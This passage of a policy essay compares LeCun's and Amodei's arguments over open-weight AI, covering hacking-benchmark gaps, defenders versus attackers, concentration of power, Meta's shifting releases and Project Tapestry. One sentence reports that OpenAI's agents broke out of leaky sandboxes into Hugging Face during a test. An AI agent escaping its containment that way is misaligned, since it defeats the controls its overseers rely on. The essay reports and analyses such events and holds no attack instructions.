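| 93 days | Raschka, general benchmarks | July 9, 2026 |
| 4 months | AISI, lower estimate | August 7, 2026 |
| 6 months | Barry, lower estimate | October 7, 2026 |
| 7 months | AISI and Barry, upper estimates | November 7, 2026 |

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, which offers a rough check. K3 finished the exercise once in ten attempts. If one success counts as passing, open weights were due 111 days after Mythos Preview, or a little under four months. But K3 averaged 17 steps, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on February 5, more than five months before K3.

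A few months is thus a fair estimate of what closed weights could buy in this case, but only under several assumptions:

- Restricting the weights of a model buys time only if no equally good open model exists. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open models in AISI's study, are both Chinese. An American rule against releasing a weaker model than those would have delayed attackers very little.
- Nobody steals the closed model's weights, and its safeguards stop most attackers from using it through the developer's service.
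- Other developers keep publishing at about the same pace. If Chinese companies also withheld their best models, the delay could become much longer.
- The gap on other hacking tests applies to long attacks. It may be larger there. AISI found open models further behind on multi-step attacks than on narrow tasks, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.
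- Defenders use the time. They have to find the faults that the new models can exploit and repair them on millions of machines.

The testers judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without further help once someone had directed it and given it network access, TechInformed reported. A great many businesses fit that description, though passing the exercise doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected bank. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged only 11 steps, so open models improved a lot within weeks.

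Closed models also improve while open ones catch up. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in four months and 2.8 in seven. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend. By the time open models reach today's level, defenders who can use the best closed models may therefore have considerably better ones. LeCun predicted that the good side would stay ahead, and on these figures it can. But its lead exists because the best models are closed, and LeCun recommends making them open.

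### The dispute over defenders

The July 2026 letter argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. It said that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses, and that relying only on closed models leaves everyone exposed if one fails or is breached.

Amodei answered that attackers seemed to him at least as likely as defenders to gain more. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He wants to settle the question for each model by testing it before release.

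Neither side measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. The letter's argument is strongest for defenders who can't use the best closed models, perhaps because they aren't allowed to send private data to an outside company or because a government has cut off their access. Many other defenders can buy access to a stronger closed model. Attackers whom closed services would refuse have more to gain from open weights. The balance depends largely on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find, and the signatories gave no evidence about that. Amodei's biological example doesn't show that open weights favour attackers in computer security, the subject of this part of the letter. He also didn't say what would happen if a Chinese company published a model that had failed his proposed tests. His suggestion that China might cooperate against biological weapons, because it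 is in danger from them too, is only a hope.

More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in August that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. The agents ran on a closed developer's own systems, so the incident is not a case of open weights causing harm. But LeCun's remedy requires whoever runs the model to build a better sandbox, and a criminal who downloads a model has no reason to do that.

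He has increasingly answered such worries with historical comparisons. At VivaTech in June 2026 he compared limits on access to AI with attempts to suppress the printing press, which he credited with making people smarter. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was objecting to an American ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5, which are closed models, so the comparison was at first about who may use a service. French Tech Journal reported that he also said email had brought spam and scams, which people had then fixed. On November 22 he accused Amodei on X of exaggerating dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal", and likened this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Amodei had already denied wanting a ban on open models.

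The comparison works if, as LeCun said at VivaTech, a model mainly spreads what people already know. But a reader needs skill and patience to follow a printed manual on breaking into computers, whereas Kimi K3 carried out the attack. Email users could live with years of spam while engineers improved their filters, but LeCun has not explained how people would get that time during a deliberately started epidemic.

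## Whether open weights speed progress and spread power

LeCun accepts some risk of misuse because he fears closed AI more. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary systems was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He gave Fridman these reasons:

1. People will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, on their phones or in smart glasses.
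2. No assistant can be unbiased, because people disagree about what counts as bias.
3. Training a good base model costs so much that only a few companies can do it.
4. If those companies keep their models closed, they control nearly everyone's source of knowledge.
5. If some of the best models are open, any government, company or group of citizens can adapt one to its own language and values.

LeCun thinks a democracy will need many AI assistants, just as it needs many newspapers, because none is neutral. Fridman had brought up Google's Gemini, which had recently produced pictures of a black George Washington. LeCun said a large company can't risk offending many people, and that whatever it does to please one group will look biased to another. He didn't blame the politics of Google's engineers.

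His examples were mostly about language. The founder of the Indian software company Infosys was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would work in all 22 of India's official languages. A former FAIR scientist wanted people in Senegal, where doctors are scarce, to get medical information in local languages. Closed developers might never have pursued either project.

It is less clear that adapted models differ much in outlook. Two assistants built on Llama share most of what they learned in training, so they may disagree less than two newspapers written by different people. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, part of an open-model effort that LeCun now advises, describes a test in which researchers trained a model further on text from particular cultures. The model then answered surveys about values differently, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This is a single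 early result, and a model that speaks Wolof is useful whatever its values are, but the result is some evidence against the fifth step.

The fourth step looks stronger than it did in 2024. The American ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5, which LeCun attacked in June 2026, showed that a government can cut other countries off from a closed model, which it can't do with open weights already stored on a server in Paris.

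LeCun repeated the power argument that month in a speech at the United Nations, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026) covered in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*. By then he was worried about companies in China as well as the United States. He also remarked that "people will just use the best system that's around", according to Belshaw's transcript. If so, his argument about power depends on his argument about speed, because a wide choice of open assistants won't protect democracy unless the open ones are about as good as the closed ones.

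### Speed, adoption and cost

LeCun cited the first Llama as an example of talent outside Silicon Valley, crediting it to twelve people in Paris. He was roughly right about the team's size, since the paper that introduced the model in February 2023 lists fourteen authors. According to the paper, they used 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about five months, which very few teams of fourteen could afford. Llama's builders also worked inside a single rich company, so their success is little evidence of what outsiders can contribute.

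Llama 2 is a better example. LeCun told Fridman that people had downloaded it millions of times and that thousands had sent ideas for improving it. He didn't say how many of the ideas Meta used.

Some of the best evidence for faster open progress is in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, but its report includes much that is unflattering to that cause. The report used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of about 4.4 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

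Open models may not keep catching up with closed ones at the same rate. A follower can move faster than a leader because it knows what works and can train on the leader's outputs, but both advantages shrink as it catches up. Most of the strongest open models also come from a few well-funded Chinese companies. Their speed is evidence that a company can publish its weights and still advance quickly, not that volunteers around the world are responsible for the progress.

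Open models are popular. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, so they probably use open models more than most people do.

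The survey gives little support to what LeCun had heard from Meta's partners, that clients were moving to open models for deployment. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. Developers who gave up on open models mostly cited the work of running them as the reason, and cost made little difference. Some companies surely do what Meta's partners described, but it doesn't seem to be usual.

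LeCun's claim about cost is better supported, though the size of the saving is uncertain. Mozilla puts the best open model's price at 60% of the closed leader's in one comparison and 30% in another. When Artificial Analysis measured the cost of whole tasks, it found a much smaller advantage for Kimi K3 over GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices for open models can also rise. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. But DeepSeek's customers can look for another company that runs the same weights for less, while a closed developer's customers have to pay the higher price or change models.

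### Amodei's answer on the same podcast

Four months after LeCun's appearance, Kantrowitz interviewed Dario Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters. The Singju Post (2025) has the transcript. Kantrowitz asked what would happen to Anthropic's business if open models became good enough for customers to swap them in. Amodei called open source "a red herring". He said business leaders were applying ideas from the last generation of technology, such as moats and commoditisation, to something that works differently, and he gave several reasons:

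- Anyone can read the source code of an open program, but nobody can see inside a model, which is why people speak of open weights.
- Many of the benefits of open source come from many people adding to the same work, and this "doesn't quite work in the same way" for models.
- Open models aren't free. Someone has to run them on expensive computers and make them fast, which is hard for large models.
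- Closed developers increasingly offer through the cloud what people want weights for, such as further training. Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers examine a model's internal activity too.

Amodei said that when a rival releases a model, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the tasks that matter. He didn't think DeepSeek's openness mattered.

His first reason is correct, but it weakens only LeCun's point about eyeballs. A hospital can still adapt a model and run it privately without understanding its weights.

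The second is the most serious challenge to LeCun's view that open weights speed progress. When two programmers fix different faults in Linux, the open-source operating system, everyone gets both repairs, but two teams that each improve Llama usually end up with two separate models. People build on each other's releases, as DeepSeek did when it trained small models from Llama and Qwen, and published methods accumulate as they do in any science. But these advances combine less directly than software fixes do, which gives some support to Amodei's view that comparing open weights to open-source software is misleading.

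Amodei was right that someone has to pay to host open models. Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 408 gigabytes even when stored at four bits each. Meta advertises it as a model for the desktop, by which it means a top-end Mac Studio. Smaller models need less hardware but score lower. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server is ten points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best for a single graphics chip is 23 points behind. But Amodei's answer doesn't refute LeCun's claim, which was only that open models cost less to run.

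The last reason is a fair answer to a customer who wants a customised model. It would not satisfy the French government, because a company that grants access through its cloud can also withdraw it. Amodei wasn't trying to address that concern, since Kantrowitz had asked about competition and neither of them mentioned democracy. He has since become friendlier to open weights on competition, agreeing in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic that they strengthen it for at least some uses and give customers more control.

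### Chips, data and licences

In Nature in 2024, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made an objection that applies directly to LeCun's argument about power. They argued that even very open AI leaves a few large companies in control of the most important resources: computing power, data, the labour of preparing it, and the means of reaching users. Companies can strengthen their position by releasing models, because outsiders build on and improve their designs for free.

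LeCun told Fridman that Meta could give models away because it already had the users, and that if somebody built a useful application on Llama, Meta could buy it. Giving models away lets more people build things, but Meta still owns WhatsApp and Instagram, through which billions of people would encounter an assistant.

LeCun now concedes part of this. In a statement for AI Alliance, he says of today's open-weight models, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." At the United Nations, he replied that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems, and that a few years later ordinary hardware running open-source software had replaced them. But that replacement worked because the hardware was cheap, while training a leading model still takes thousands of scarce chips.

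A more modest reply is that people can gain some power without matching the leading AI developers. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. It also describes East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Neither group needs a frontier model. Both control a tool that matters to them, though they have no influence over the assistants most people use.

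The dispute over Llama's licence is partly about the same thing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in 2023 to Meta using the term for Llama 2 because its licence didn't meet that definition. The definition forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask its permission, and banned certain uses, including military ones. The first restriction affects only a few very large companies, and many people would approve of the second, but both show that Meta decided who could use Llama and for what, which nobody can do with Linux.

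A better licence would still leave a larger problem, the lack of information about training data. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data, which the Initiative's definition for AI asks for. Without it, outsiders can't check what shaped the opinions in a model's answers. That ought to matter more to LeCun than the licence, because he worries about hidden bias. Mozilla notes that a Swiss public consortium has done better, releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code.

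### Meta's turn to closed models

LeCun's argument depends on someone continuing to pay for new models and give them away. Between 2023 and 2025 he could point to Meta. But Meta had never promised to continue, and the reason he gave Fridman, that openness did the company no harm, is a reason to continue only as long as Meta's managers believe it.

Meta had begun to hedge on open weights by July 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, without the weights. Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because only selected partners had API access. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

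Meta did so within months. On August 10 it launched the Muse Glimmer family, open models small enough for a laptop, Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that made much the same argument LeCun had made for years, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

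The larger Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a tool for coding and agents. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta had given the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of an internal risk framework. But Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

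Meta closed its newest model, reopened part of its range, and now publishes its second-best model. That is still generous compared with its American rivals, but it doesn't give LeCun what he asked for if people will just use the best system available. Nobody can take back the old Llama weights, but they become less useful every month.

LeCun doesn't seem to have left Meta in protest against this. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July 2026 he had left to build "world models", the alternative to language models that he had described to Kantrowitz. He did have one disappointment over openness. He told the United Nations that he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important part in a jointly trained global model, and that "that didn't quite fly".

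### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, announced Project Tapestry, with LeCun as chief science adviser. The project is meant to remove dependence on any one company's goodwill. The Alliance quoted LeCun as saying that AI "should not be controlled by a handful of private entities".

Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers and data. It sends only the updated weights to a central point, which combines them with everyone else's and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats. A country could therefore help train the model on its archives without handing them to anyone. Each participant may also make its own version of the result. If this works on a large scale, it will be a good answer to Amodei's point that contributions to models don't accumulate.

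About 50 people attended the founding workshop in Paris in May, according to Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages and has since joined. LeCun told the United Nations that participants came from countries including India, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and from IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The consortium that AI Alliance lists is smaller:

- BharatGen, an Indian AI project that joined in June
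- Monash University in Australia and Stony Brook University in New York
- the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic
- OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA, which joined for the second stage

None of the chip makers is on it.

The first stage ended on September 1, 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any data, and a site could continue when another lost its connection. But when the researchers halved how often the sites combined their weights, the result was about a third worse, so the method needs frequent communication. The Indian site also had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. This is the problem Widder and colleagues described on a small scale, since the participant with the most chips had the most influence on its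 own model and learned least from the other.

Tapestry, LeCun's alternative to relying on companies' goodwill, has shown that the technique runs, but it hasn't yet produced a model that anyone would choose over Kimi or Muse. It planned a small first base model for the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier model for summer 2027 at the earliest, if it could find enough chips, data and money.

### Commercial motives

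Each side has accused the other of presenting business interests as principle. By LeCun's own account to Fridman, Meta earns money from advertising and business customers, so free models cost it little and may bring it useful improvements. A company that sells access to models has the opposite interest. Amodei told Kantrowitz in July 2025 that most of Anthropic's sales came through its API, and a good free model competes directly with that API.

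LeCun has accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that governments would outlaw open models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. In August 2026 Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules.

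Amodei denied the motive in his July statement. He wrote that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". His competitors' behaviour is some evidence that business interest alone doesn't determine a company's position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, and both signed the letter defending open weights. However, signing had little downside for them, and Anthropic lost some goodwill among developers by refusing. In any case, a business motive doesn't show whether an argument is sound, since Meta would profit from openness and Anthropic from caution even if LeCun were right about democracy and Amodei about viruses.

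Amodei gave a fuller answer on X, which *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) dates to August 15, 2026. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can also disperse power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because better models need more computing power. In his view, open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most chips, so they are "nowhere near a sufficient solution".

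He also offered evidence against the charge of self-interest. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the federal testing Anthropic wants would be stricter for the leading models than for those behind them. Such rules burden Anthropic more than a start-up, which is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to crush small rivals.

Tests could hold back the most capable open models. Amodei supports testing open models as they approach the frontier. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitor users, but an open developer can't rely on either. So the same test would probably stop an open model sooner and keep the best systems closed, which is the outcome LeCun fears.

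Amodei's institutions would also have to serve people outside the United States. An American agency could restrain Anthropic without giving anyone in Senegal a say, and the American government itself shut foreigners out of Fable. Amodei wants testing to be global, but he hasn't explained how smaller countries would help run it.
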